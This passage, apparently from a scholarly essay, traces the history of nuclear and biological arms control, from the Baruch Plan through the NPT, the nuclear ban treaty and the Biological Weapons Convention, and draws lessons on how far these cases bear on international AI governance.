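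Wallace also made a more fundamental criticism. The Soviet Union, he wrote, had only two advantages in negotiating, which were American ignorance of its scientists' progress and of how much uranium and thorium it had. Baruch's plan called for a survey of raw materials at the start, so Moscow would have to reveal its supplies at once and probably its scientific progress soon after. The United States would meanwhile keep its bombs, factories, long-range aircraft and bases. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could gather the information and then abandon the process, losing little. Truman dismissed Wallace in September 1946 for criticizing his policy towards the Soviet Union.

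Gromyko's proposal to disarm before inspections began put the risk on the Americans. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, explains that officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet troops in Europe. If the United States destroyed its bombs and the Soviet Union then cheated or blocked inspection, the United States would have lost that counterweight and learned nothing. Baruch told the commission that nobody would trust a simple promise to renounce a weapon.

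The game between two states from the previous section can show how this affects an agreement. In that game, a state preferred restraint if it thought the chance of its rival's restraint was greater than 1/c, where c is the loss that each suffers from a race. Suppose a state that moves first suffers an extra loss L if its rival then defects. The payoff from unreturned restraint falls from −c to −(c + L), and the confidence needed for restraint rises to (1 + L)/(c + L). An L of 2 raises it from one half to three quarters when c = 2, but from one tenth to only one quarter when c = 10. A government that thinks a race would be ruinous can therefore accept going first on much weaker evidence of good faith. In 1946 neither government feared a race that much, and each had drafted a plan that required the other to move first and risk losing L.

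A neutral order would have been hard to design even with goodwill, since only the United States had bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have given the Americans enough information to rule out a secret Soviet bomb programme without seeming to the Soviet leadership like a threat to the state's survival.

The Soviet position shifted slightly in the autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, discusses papers from Stalin's archive in which a scientific adviser warned that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov suggested calling for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. On 14 December a committee of the whole General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on reducing armaments that used much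 of Molotov's wording.

Despite this unanimity, governments disagreed about who would inspect whom, and when. At the end of the month the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Only the Security Council could take the plan further, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. The plan had failed by early 1947, though delegates kept debating it into 1948.

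### Bomb programmes and secrecy laws

In August 1945, three months before the Truman–Attlee–King declaration, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation of the Smyth Report, the official American account of how the Manhattan Project worked. The Americans also kept building bombs, and in July 1946, while the commission was meeting, they exploded two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effect on warships.

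Congress was also writing a domestic law on atomic energy. Senator Brien McMahon introduced his bill in December 1945, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The McMahon Act, officially the Atomic Energy Act, moved the bomb programme from the army to a civilian commission. It also made the government the owner of all material that could fuel a bomb, created a special category of secret atomic information, and allowed the death penalty for passing on such information with intent to harm the United States. Even Britain, a partner in building the bomb, lost access to this information, and it soon decided to make its own bomb.

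The Act barred exchanges with other countries on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. Legislators had written Baruch's sequence of control before sharing into domestic law. Many of the scientists who wanted international control had spent 1946 campaigning for civilian control instead. Zaidi and Dafoe think this left them less time to examine the plans going to the United Nations.

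Both the Soviet programme and McMahon's bill came before Baruch's speech, so neither was a response to the failure of his plan. Governments were already funding and legislating under the national security frame while they negotiated under the global one. The global frame partly explains the American offer. No other weapon of the 1940s prompted a major power to propose anything so intrusive, and Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the proposal partly to public fear of atomic war and to the scientists' campaign. But the offer never became a binding rule, and neither government changed its conduct.

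### Would a different frame have changed the result?

Sears argues that a narrative of threat to the nation prevailed over one of threat to humanity. The American record fits this fairly well. Early in 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring, the diplomat George Kennan sent Washington his "Long Telegram" on Soviet expansionism, and the Soviet Union missed a deadline for leaving Iran. Support for international control fell, and by the middle of the year Truman had lost interest. In 1947 even Oppenheimer asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. But the spying and the dispute over Iran were real, so some of what looks like the effect of a narrative was a reasonable response to events.

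The narrative had more influence of its own where officials were wrong about the facts. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Few people could challenge this estimate because he controlled the secret information behind it, and Truman believed him. The Soviet Union needed four years, close to what Bush and Conant had predicted. American planners were also wrong about their own strength. A war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. These errors made the monopoly look more valuable than it was (a larger prize in the game) and an arms race look less dangerous (a lower c). A more open debate might have corrected them, which could have led to a more generous American offer. But it would not have changed how policy was made in Moscow, where Stalin decided atomic matters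 himself.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) offers a second explanation, based on timing. While the bomb was new, Truman was only half persuaded of the danger and Stalin was not persuaded at all. By the time most people recognized the danger, armed forces and alliances had come to depend on the weapon. Scholars call this pattern the Collingridge dilemma, and Rabitz also described it for nuclear power. The explanation implies that a frame could have mattered if it had persuaded both leaders early enough.

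That opening was very small. Secrecy prevented almost any public discussion before Hiroshima, and Stalin's crash programme started in the same month as the bombing. Lock-in also seems to explain the weapons' survival better than the talks' failure. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 but more than 10,000 by 1959. In 1946 there was still little to dismantle, and the main obstacle was what each government expected the other to do.

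The third explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. He seems to have had little fear of the bomb's destructive power or of an arms race, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. If he was right, no change in Western language could have saved the talks. But Gromyko also said that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either, so Stalin's refusal may have depended partly on what he expected Truman to do, as it would in an assurance game. Stalin's apparent indifference to an arms race makes that less likely, though historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

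Under both Sears's explanation and the lock-in explanation, a different frame might have changed the result, but only if both governments had adopted it. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to make international control fail. They list five unlikely circumstances in which it might have succeeded. One is leaders fearing an arms race far more than they did, which a different frame might conceivably have caused. The other four are a Soviet Union content with junior status, less conflict between the two countries' interests, equal military power, and the United States stopping the Soviet programme by force.

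Lewis-Jones argues that states will protect humanity's survival only if they come to see it as part of their own national security. The Franck Report had tried to make that case to American officials. Nobody made it persuasively to Stalin, for whom national security meant having a bomb. If American officials had framed the issue differently, they could probably have made a fairer proposal, and negotiations might have lasted longer, but a treaty seems much less likely.

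### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI researchers often return to this episode. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She concludes that the analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are not very similar. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, gives examples of failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Because she reviewed only works that use the nuclear comparison, her study cannot show whether another historical comparison would have been more informative.

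Of the lessons from this period, the one about fairness between rivals applies best to AI. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who believe the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect that, for the same reason, rivals would reject any AI agreement that preserves one country's lead. The problem of who goes first would also arise with AI. If two countries agreed to limit the training of advanced models, each would want to inspect the other's data centres before slowing down its own.

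The comparison is weaker when it comes to inspection. Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants could build their plan around uranium, a physical material that every bomb programme needed. Several works in Hatz's review propose advanced computer chips as the equivalent for AI, since they are also physical and few companies can make them. But chips don't emit radiation that would help inspectors find them, and a finished model can be copied and released, after which controlling the chips that trained it achieves much less. Private companies also develop most AI and already sell it throughout the economy, whereas in 1946 governments owned the atomic programmes and the commercial value of atomic energy was still uncertain.

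Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in ways that affect how governments see the stakes. Everyone at the United Nations in 1946 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, but there is no agreement about what AI could do. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having, so the benefit of racing could keep growing.

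Agreement on AI may be easier in one respect. In 1946 only the United States had atomic weapons, so it was hard to find a Soviet concession that matched what the Americans would give up. Knowledge of AI is spread across many countries and companies, and rivals with similar capabilities could accept similar limits at the same time. That would remove much of the dispute over who goes first, provided neither side believed it was about to pull far ahead.

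## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaty banning nuclear weapons

The great powers took another two decades to agree on a treaty about who could have the bomb. By then the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964) had each tested one. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) left the existing arsenals in place and was meant to stop other countries from building their own. The United States and the Soviet Union had promoted it largely for their own security. In 2017 a different group of governments adopted a treaty that bans the weapons outright. Its supporters based their case on the harm nuclear explosions do to people, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

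### Why the superpowers wanted the same treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. American officials feared that every new arsenal would add to the risk of accidents and of local wars that drew in the United States. Soviet leaders worried most about West Germany. NATO was discussing a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several member countries, and the Soviets thought this would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. The talks in Geneva made little progress until the United States dropped the idea. In August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts of the treaty.

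The preamble to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), uses the language of the global security frame. It begins with the devastation that a nuclear war would bring upon "all mankind", then gives the spread of nuclear weapons as a cause of that danger. If their spread does make nuclear war more likely, a measure that protects the superpowers' position also protects everyone else, which is the positive linkage that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe.

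Unlike the Baruch Plan, the new treaty didn't require either superpower to give up any bombs or trust the other to hold back. Each wanted other countries to stay non-nuclear whatever its rival did, so the words about mankind probably weren't what persuaded Washington or Moscow. Those words may have mattered more to the countries agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons, since few governments could have defended a treaty whose stated purpose was to protect two superpowers. Some smaller countries also wanted such a treaty for their own reasons. Ireland had proposed one at the UN in 1958, and the General Assembly backed the idea unanimously in 1961.

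### The bargain and its inspectors

The NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promised not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone. All other members promised not to make or acquire them, and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV confirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

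The bargain also helped many non-nuclear countries that were willing to forgo the bomb as long as their neighbours did too, because inspections make each government more confident that its neighbours aren't building one.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Each non-nuclear member declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors use seals, cameras and samples to check the declarations. These checks are called safeguards. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five security agreements and their lessons for AI, explains that inspectors report discrepancies to a board of 35 countries. Thirteen have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and 22 are elected for two years. The board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, but the agency itself cannot impose sanctions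 or use force.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections have a mixed record. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. They had been checking only what Iraq declared. States responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. In North Korea, samples taken in 1992 indicated that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The finding proved correct, but the United States invaded anyway.

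Iran was a harder case. In 2002 an exiled opposition group, rather than the IAEA, exposed its secret facilities. Inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a deal reached in 2015, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. Wasil and colleagues report that IAEA inspections showed Iran still complying at first after the United States withdrew in 2018, and that Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened. The inspectors monitored compliance as intended, but they couldn't make either government keep the deal.

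### Who stayed out, and what happened in 2026

India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only countries that have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty's members have never settled whether North Korea left lawfully, so counts of the membership are either 190 or 191.

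Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, fewer than Kennedy feared. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory and joined too. The treaty is only one reason for this. American security guarantees gave Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and some countries never wanted one. But a government that wanted one had to break a formal promise, hide from inspectors and risk sanctions, and it could no longer assume that its neighbours were also seeking a bomb.

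The promise to disarm has a weaker record. The nuclear powers had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. In January 2025 they had 12,241, nine-tenths of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of the cuts followed the end of the Cold War and separate agreements between Washington and Moscow, which had their own inspections. Russia halted those inspections in 2022, and New START, the last of the agreements, expired in February 2026. The president of the UN General Assembly said this left strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

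NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and their final document needs unanimous approval. They last agreed on one in 2010. A dispute over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction prevented agreement in 2015, and Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant did so in 2022. The 2026 conference began two months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. On 22 May, after four weeks of talks, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward.

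*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) cites diplomats who said the American delegation had insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had also kept inspectors away from the sites the United States bombed in June 2025. Negotiators had already weakened the text by removing a direct call for talks on a successor to New START and any mention of North Korea's programme, but the conference still did not agree on it.

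Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the conference's failure on its focus on a single regional dispute and argues that these conferences shouldn't centre on such issues. That would make agreement easier, but the document would then omit the cases in which the treaty is under most strain. Viet called a third failure disastrous, but Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the missing document a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). The treaty's obligations remain in force without a final document. Delegates from all sides praised the treaty throughout the conference, but their shared belief in its purpose was not enough to produce even a non-binding text.

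### From state security to human suffering

The campaign for a ban grew out of frustration with Article VI. Governments without nuclear weapons had demanded disarmament for decades, and the nuclear powers had replied that their security didn't yet allow it. While the discussion was about strategic stability, the countries with the weapons were also the recognized experts.

The final document of the 2010 NPT conference expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers had accepted the phrase, which gave the other governments a new starting point. Norway, Mexico and Austria worked with the Red Cross and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of activist groups, to make those consequences the main subject. Earlier campaigns had used the same approach to win treaties against landmines in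 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008.

Norway invited governments to Oslo in March 2013, and 127 sent delegates. Doctors, relief workers and scientists described what a nuclear explosion would do to a city, its hospitals and the food supply. The chair concluded that no state or international body could give the victims adequate help. The five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT stayed away, arguing that the meeting would distract from practical steps towards disarmament.

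Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki testified to 146 governments at the second conference, in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014. The Mexican chair said it was time to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The third conference, in Vienna that December, drew 158 governments, including the United States and Britain for the first time. Austria closed it with a pledge, later joined by more than 100 countries, to "fill the legal gap" on prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons. The organizers had moved from presenting evidence about injuries to demanding a ban in under two years.

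In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. On 7 July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The same day, the United States, Britain and France announced that they never intended to join. The treaty bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, and requires help for victims of past use and testing. It entered into force in January 2021.

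This humanitarian frame resembles the global security frame because it treats the weapons as everyone's concern, but it doesn't depend on a threat to humanity's survival, since the harm from one bomb on one city is enough to support it. In *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) contrast ICAN with the physicists and philosophers who signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in 1955. The manifesto warned of the end of the human race and concluded that states must accept limits on their sovereignty. ICAN speaks mainly of illegality, immorality and suffering, and the treaty it won leaves sovereignty largely intact. Members are to designate an authority to verify disarmament, but it would have no power to coerce anyone.

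The new frame also changed who could take part. Any country can speak about burns and radiation sickness, and a conference on those subjects can proceed without the nuclear powers. The organizers changed the procedure at the same time. NPT review conferences and the UN's disarmament forum in Geneva need consensus, but the 2017 conference could decide by vote. The frame gave governments a reason to use a forum without a veto, and it's hard to say which change did more to produce the treaty. Neither change produced the great-power consensus that Sears thought necessary.

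### What the two treaties changed

The ban treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty then had 75 parties, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). The parties agreed on a UN programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of financial help, but put off creating a trust fund. They also called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command systems.

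| Outcome level | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Regular reviews; 130 countries took part in 2026 | Almost 150 countries took part in 2026, including 46 observers |
| Institutions and money | Inspections by the IAEA, which already existed | Programme for victims of nuclear tests; trust fund postponed |
| Binding rules | Nearly every country, with weaker duties for the five nuclear powers | 75 countries, none with nuclear weapons |
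| Changed conduct | Probably fewer nuclear-armed countries; little direct effect on existing arsenals | No visible effect on existing arsenals |

Most parties to the ban had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so joining required little change in their conduct. The nine governments with nuclear weapons are modernizing their arsenals, and some are enlarging them. So far, the record supports the criticism that framing nuclear weapons as a humanitarian issue produced a treaty but did not change the nuclear powers' conduct.

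Many supporters never expected those governments to sign early. They expect the ban to work through stigma, as people in nuclear-armed and allied countries come to see the weapons as shameful. *Post-nuclear worldmaking and counter-hegemony* (Vaughan, 2024) calls the political work around the treaty a useful first step. On this view, the treaty should first affect the governments and companies that the nuclear powers rely on.

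The ban treaty might affect weapons makers through banks and pension funds. In January 2018, six months after the vote on the treaty, the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its shares in companies involved in making nuclear weapons. If enough investors did this, the companies might find it more expensive to raise money. But the direct effect on production is probably small, because other investors can buy the shares and the companies' main customers are governments that consider the weapons vital and can pay more.

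The argument about allies is better supported, and some of the evidence comes from the treaty's opponents. In October 2016 the US government wrote to its NATO allies urging them to vote against negotiations, because a ban could interfere with joint nuclear planning and the movement of nuclear-armed forces. This suggests that it did not consider the treaty meaningless. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands, all NATO members, attended the first meeting of the parties in 2022 as observers.

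But stigma can evidently weaken when governments feel threatened. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland joined NATO, a nuclear alliance, in 2023. Sweden joined in 2024, although it had voted for the ban in 2017. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

At the 2026 conference, ICAN's Melissa Parke cited two signs that the treaty banning nuclear weapons was influencing the nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry concerning the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened its compensation law for test victims. The timing and the subjects, which are both central to the treaty, suggest the treaty may have played a part. But France already had the law, and both measures address past tests rather than present weapons.

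A slow effect is hard to rule out after less than ten years, and hard to test, because supporters can always say that disarmament needs more time. A fairer test would look for intermediate steps, such as an ally that stops hosting American bombs or a nuclear power that reduces the role of its weapons and cites public pressure as a reason. Neither had happened by the end of 2026.

### Why policy makers live with the danger

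*Nuclear Weapons and Putin's War* (Ritchie, 2023) describes nuclear politics as a contest between people who consider the weapons legitimate and necessary and people who consider them illegitimate and dangerous. Ritchie writes that the first group remains deeply embedded in the centres of power. But this does not explain why officials who know what a nuclear war would do don't treat the risk as an emergency.

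Uchaev and Kvartalnov look for the answer in ideas about time. Taking nuclear weapons seriously as a threat to humanity means accepting that human history could end. They argue that the system of sovereign states assumes the opposite, that time continues indefinitely and states go on competing. They trace this assumption to early modern Europe, where the state displaced the belief that all Christians shared a destiny in the coming end of the world. Rulers in France and England banned apocalyptic prophecies. A modern state asks its citizens to die for it if necessary, which makes sense only if the world will still exist afterwards.

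Uchaev and Kvartalnov draw two predictions from this conflict. People who grasp that humanity could end will want an authority above states, as the drafters of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan did in 1946. Where states remain sovereign, officials will reinterpret the weapons as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov call this "eternalizing" the threat and find three forms of it. Some strategists, such as Herman Kahn in 1960, argued that a nuclear war need not be catastrophic. Others expected technology to solve the problem, as in Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The third form is religious, and Uchaev and Kvartalnov see a hint of it in Vladimir Putin's 2018 remark that Russians would go to heaven as martyrs after a nuclear exchange.

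The difference between finite and indefinite time also affects how risk adds up. If the chance of nuclear war is p in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A risk of 1% a year looks tolerable to a leader with a four-year term, because the total is about 4% over the term, but it comes to 63% over a century. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a fifth each year, the total for all time is about 5%, so an official who assumes that the danger will keep shrinking can accept it without being irrational. Uchaev and Kvartalnov think neither a constant risk nor a steadily shrinking one is realistic, since the risk has risen and fallen in cycles.

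In their 2024 study, Uchaev and Kvartalnov find the same pattern in the 1940s debates on atomic control and in later climate negotiations. If they are right, a speaker who uses the global security frame and makes the threat to humanity fully clear will seem to be asking states to give up their sovereignty, which officials who serve those states have strong reasons to resist. The NPT fits this account well, since it set no date for disarmament and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The humanitarian campaign avoided the conflict over sovereignty by asking for less, which may be why so many governments could support it.

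However, Uchaev and Kvartalnov chose examples that illustrate their theory, and they call the 2023 exercise an initial test. A simpler explanation is that governments keep nuclear weapons because they believe the weapons deter attack. Another, from Lewis-Jones, is that nuclear weapons have become part of the identity of the states that own them, so disarmament feels like a loss. Strategists can evidently imagine a nuclear catastrophe in detail without concluding that states must disarm. In a wargame he cites about a conflict over Taiwan, 3 of 15 rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties.

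The late Cold War challenges the theory more directly. In 1985 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In the following years their governments agreed to deep cuts to their arsenals and intrusive inspections without creating any authority above the two states. Leaders can apparently recognize the danger and act on it while keeping their sovereignty. Uchaev and Kvartalnov reply that rivalry erodes such gains unless strong institutions protect them. The end of inspections in 2022 and the expiry of New START in 2026 are consistent with that, although the cuts had lasted for more than three decades.

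## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons that spread disease or toxins (poisons that living things produce). It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it without providing for inspectors, although their nuclear cuts of the late 1980s had them. The preamble is written in the name of all mankind, but the treaty owes much to a decision that President Richard Nixon made in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union.

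### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The United States had worked on biological weapons since 1943. By the late 1960s the army was producing anthrax bacteria and other agents in Arkansas and had sprayed microbes over the Pacific in tests. The public paid more attention to chemical weapons. In March 1968 nerve gas killed several thousand sheep near a test site in Utah, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Congress and the press treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. In April 1969 the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of both, and Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered one a month later.

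The military value of biological weapons was doubtful. An infection takes days to disable a soldier, sunlight kills many microbes, and a change of wind can carry them back over friendly troops. But the Pacific tests suggested that one aircraft could infect people over a very large area, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of making the weapons. It was less clear what they would add to an arsenal that already held thousands of nuclear warheads. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against it.

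Poorer countries might see more value in biological weapons. The weapons are cheap, so a government that could never afford a nuclear programme might still acquire the means to kill on a similar scale. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, argued that American work on the weapons would encourage other countries to develop their own. This argument is stronger if the weapons work well, so it could appeal to officials who believed the Pacific test results as well as to those who thought the weapons useless.

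There was also a diplomatic reason. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Every other nuclear power had joined it, but the US Senate had never approved it. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarizes a letter in which Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told Kissinger that his delegation would face considerable difficulties if policy remained unsettled. Historians at the State Department write that Nixon's announcement was meant to prepare the way for the Senate to approve the Protocol.

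On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines, and would dispose of its stocks. He did not ask other countries to do the same in return. He extended the policy to toxins in February 1970, and the army finished destroying the stocks in 1973.

### From the British draft to a treaty

Britain had proposed a treaty before Nixon's announcement. In 1968 its diplomats suggested dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which many armies still valued. They presented a draft in Geneva in July 1969. They accepted that inspectors could not reliably verify a ban, but thought it worth having anyway. Their draft would at least have let the UN Secretary-General investigate claims that a country had used biological weapons.

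The Soviet Union objected that a separate treaty on biological weapons would make chemical weapons look more acceptable, and for almost two years it insisted on banning both together. In March 1971 it suddenly proposed a treaty on biological weapons and toxins alone. Historians still know little about why it changed its position. The Soviet leaders wanted better relations with Washington, and the United States had already given up its own biological weapons, so they may have thought they would lose little by agreeing to a treaty. The new Soviet draft left out the investigations that Britain had wanted, and the Americans accepted this. In August the two superpowers submitted identical texts, as they had for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

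The General Assembly endorsed the convention in December 1971 with no votes against. The treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in 1975. China and France did not join until 1984, so only three of the five permanent members of the Security Council were parties at first.

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. They also give up equipment for delivering such agents as weapons. The definition of banned agents covers microbes that nobody had imagined in 1972. Under it, the same bacteria in the same tank may be legal or illegal depending on what the owner intends to do with them.

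A country in the convention that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Any permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct.

### Whose security?

Sears counted the convention among the cases in which the great powers accepted that humanity as a whole needed protection. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells saw national security as the stepping stone to the convention. If Sears is right, the great powers have put humanity first before and might do so again with AI. If Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are right, global agreement on AI may have to wait until governments conclude that restraint serves their own national interests.

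The public statements support both readings. Nixon said in November 1969 that biological weapons might cause global epidemics and that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". When he sent the convention to the Senate in August 1972, he said it would improve the security of "the United States and the world community", according to *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (Byron, 2012).

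Papers that officials wrote for each other are better evidence. The National Security Archive (2001), a research group in Washington, has published key documents on Nixon's decision, and the State Department's collection includes a ten-page summary of the options that Kissinger's staff prepared. These papers would support Sears's reading if they showed that the officials who drew up the options treated harm to other populations as a reason to give up the weapons, even if that made the United States somewhat less secure. If that harm appeared mainly in drafts of the speech, officials probably used the frame to present a decision they had reached on other grounds.

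Chemical weapons offer another test. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), published by the State Department, records the decision. Its first item abolishes the term "chemical and biological warfare" and orders officials to refer to two separate programmes. The United States kept its chemical weapons so that it could retaliate in kind. Nerve gas is hardly more humane than anthrax, but American commanders thought it more useful. The risk of a global epidemic does not easily explain the different treatment, because anthrax and most of the other agents in the American stockpile rarely or never spread from one person to another.

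It also matters that Nixon set no conditions. In the game between two states, the United States had almost nothing to gain by racing alone, so restraint was the better choice whatever the Soviet Union did. A government worried mainly about humanity would have cared a great deal whether the Soviet Union kept its weapons, and would probably have pressed harder for a way to check.

On the American side, the evidence favours Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells. But their account says that "states" dismantled their programmes first, which the Soviet Union did not do. Older ideas about humanity also influenced the national calculation. The weapons had little military value partly because commanders could not count on a president ever allowing their use, and decades of revulsion at poison and disease as methods of war had helped to make them unusable. The same revulsion caused Yost's difficulties at the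 UN. The global frame may therefore have influenced the decision by changing what counted as an American interest, which would be hard to detect in any document.

Soviet records would matter most for Sears's theory, which requires more than one great power to have accepted the danger to humanity. The Soviet government's full reasoning in 1971 is not public, but its later conduct is well known.

### The secret Soviet programme

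The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972, promising to end its biological weapons programme, but then made the programme much larger. In 1973 it set up a network of laboratories and factories, later known as Biopreparat, that officially made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and the armed forces' own laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to make microbes resistant to antibiotics.

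The Soviet Union may have cheated partly because it expected the Americans to do the same. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the American programme had become more secret. The United States had in fact destroyed its weapons, but it had no agreed way to prove this, and its continuing defensive research could look suspicious to outsiders.

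In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but the convention gave it no right to visit the city. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had helped persuade the White House to renounce biological weapons in 1969, considered the meat story plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that mapped where the victims had been at the time of the leak and found that the locations formed a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

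Wasil and colleagues note that defectors, rather than the convention itself, exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the work. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had continued and ordered it to stop. Russia then agreed to allow British and American visits, but the visits ended within a few years and never included its main military laboratories. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

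A simple calculation shows why the promise had so little force. Suppose a government gains 1 by cheating in secret and loses 4 if others catch it, which happens with probability d. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − d) − 4d, or 1 − 5d, which is positive as long as d is below one in five. A heavier penalty would lower that threshold, but if d is close to zero, almost no penalty is heavy enough to deter cheating. The Soviet Union faced no inspections, and it could veto any penalty in the Security Council.

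The Biological Weapons Convention did not determine what either superpower did with its weapons. It was binding, it was framed in terms of mankind, and both superpowers supported it, but the Soviet Union, where nobody could check compliance, did not change its conduct. The United States had ended its offensive program before the convention existed.

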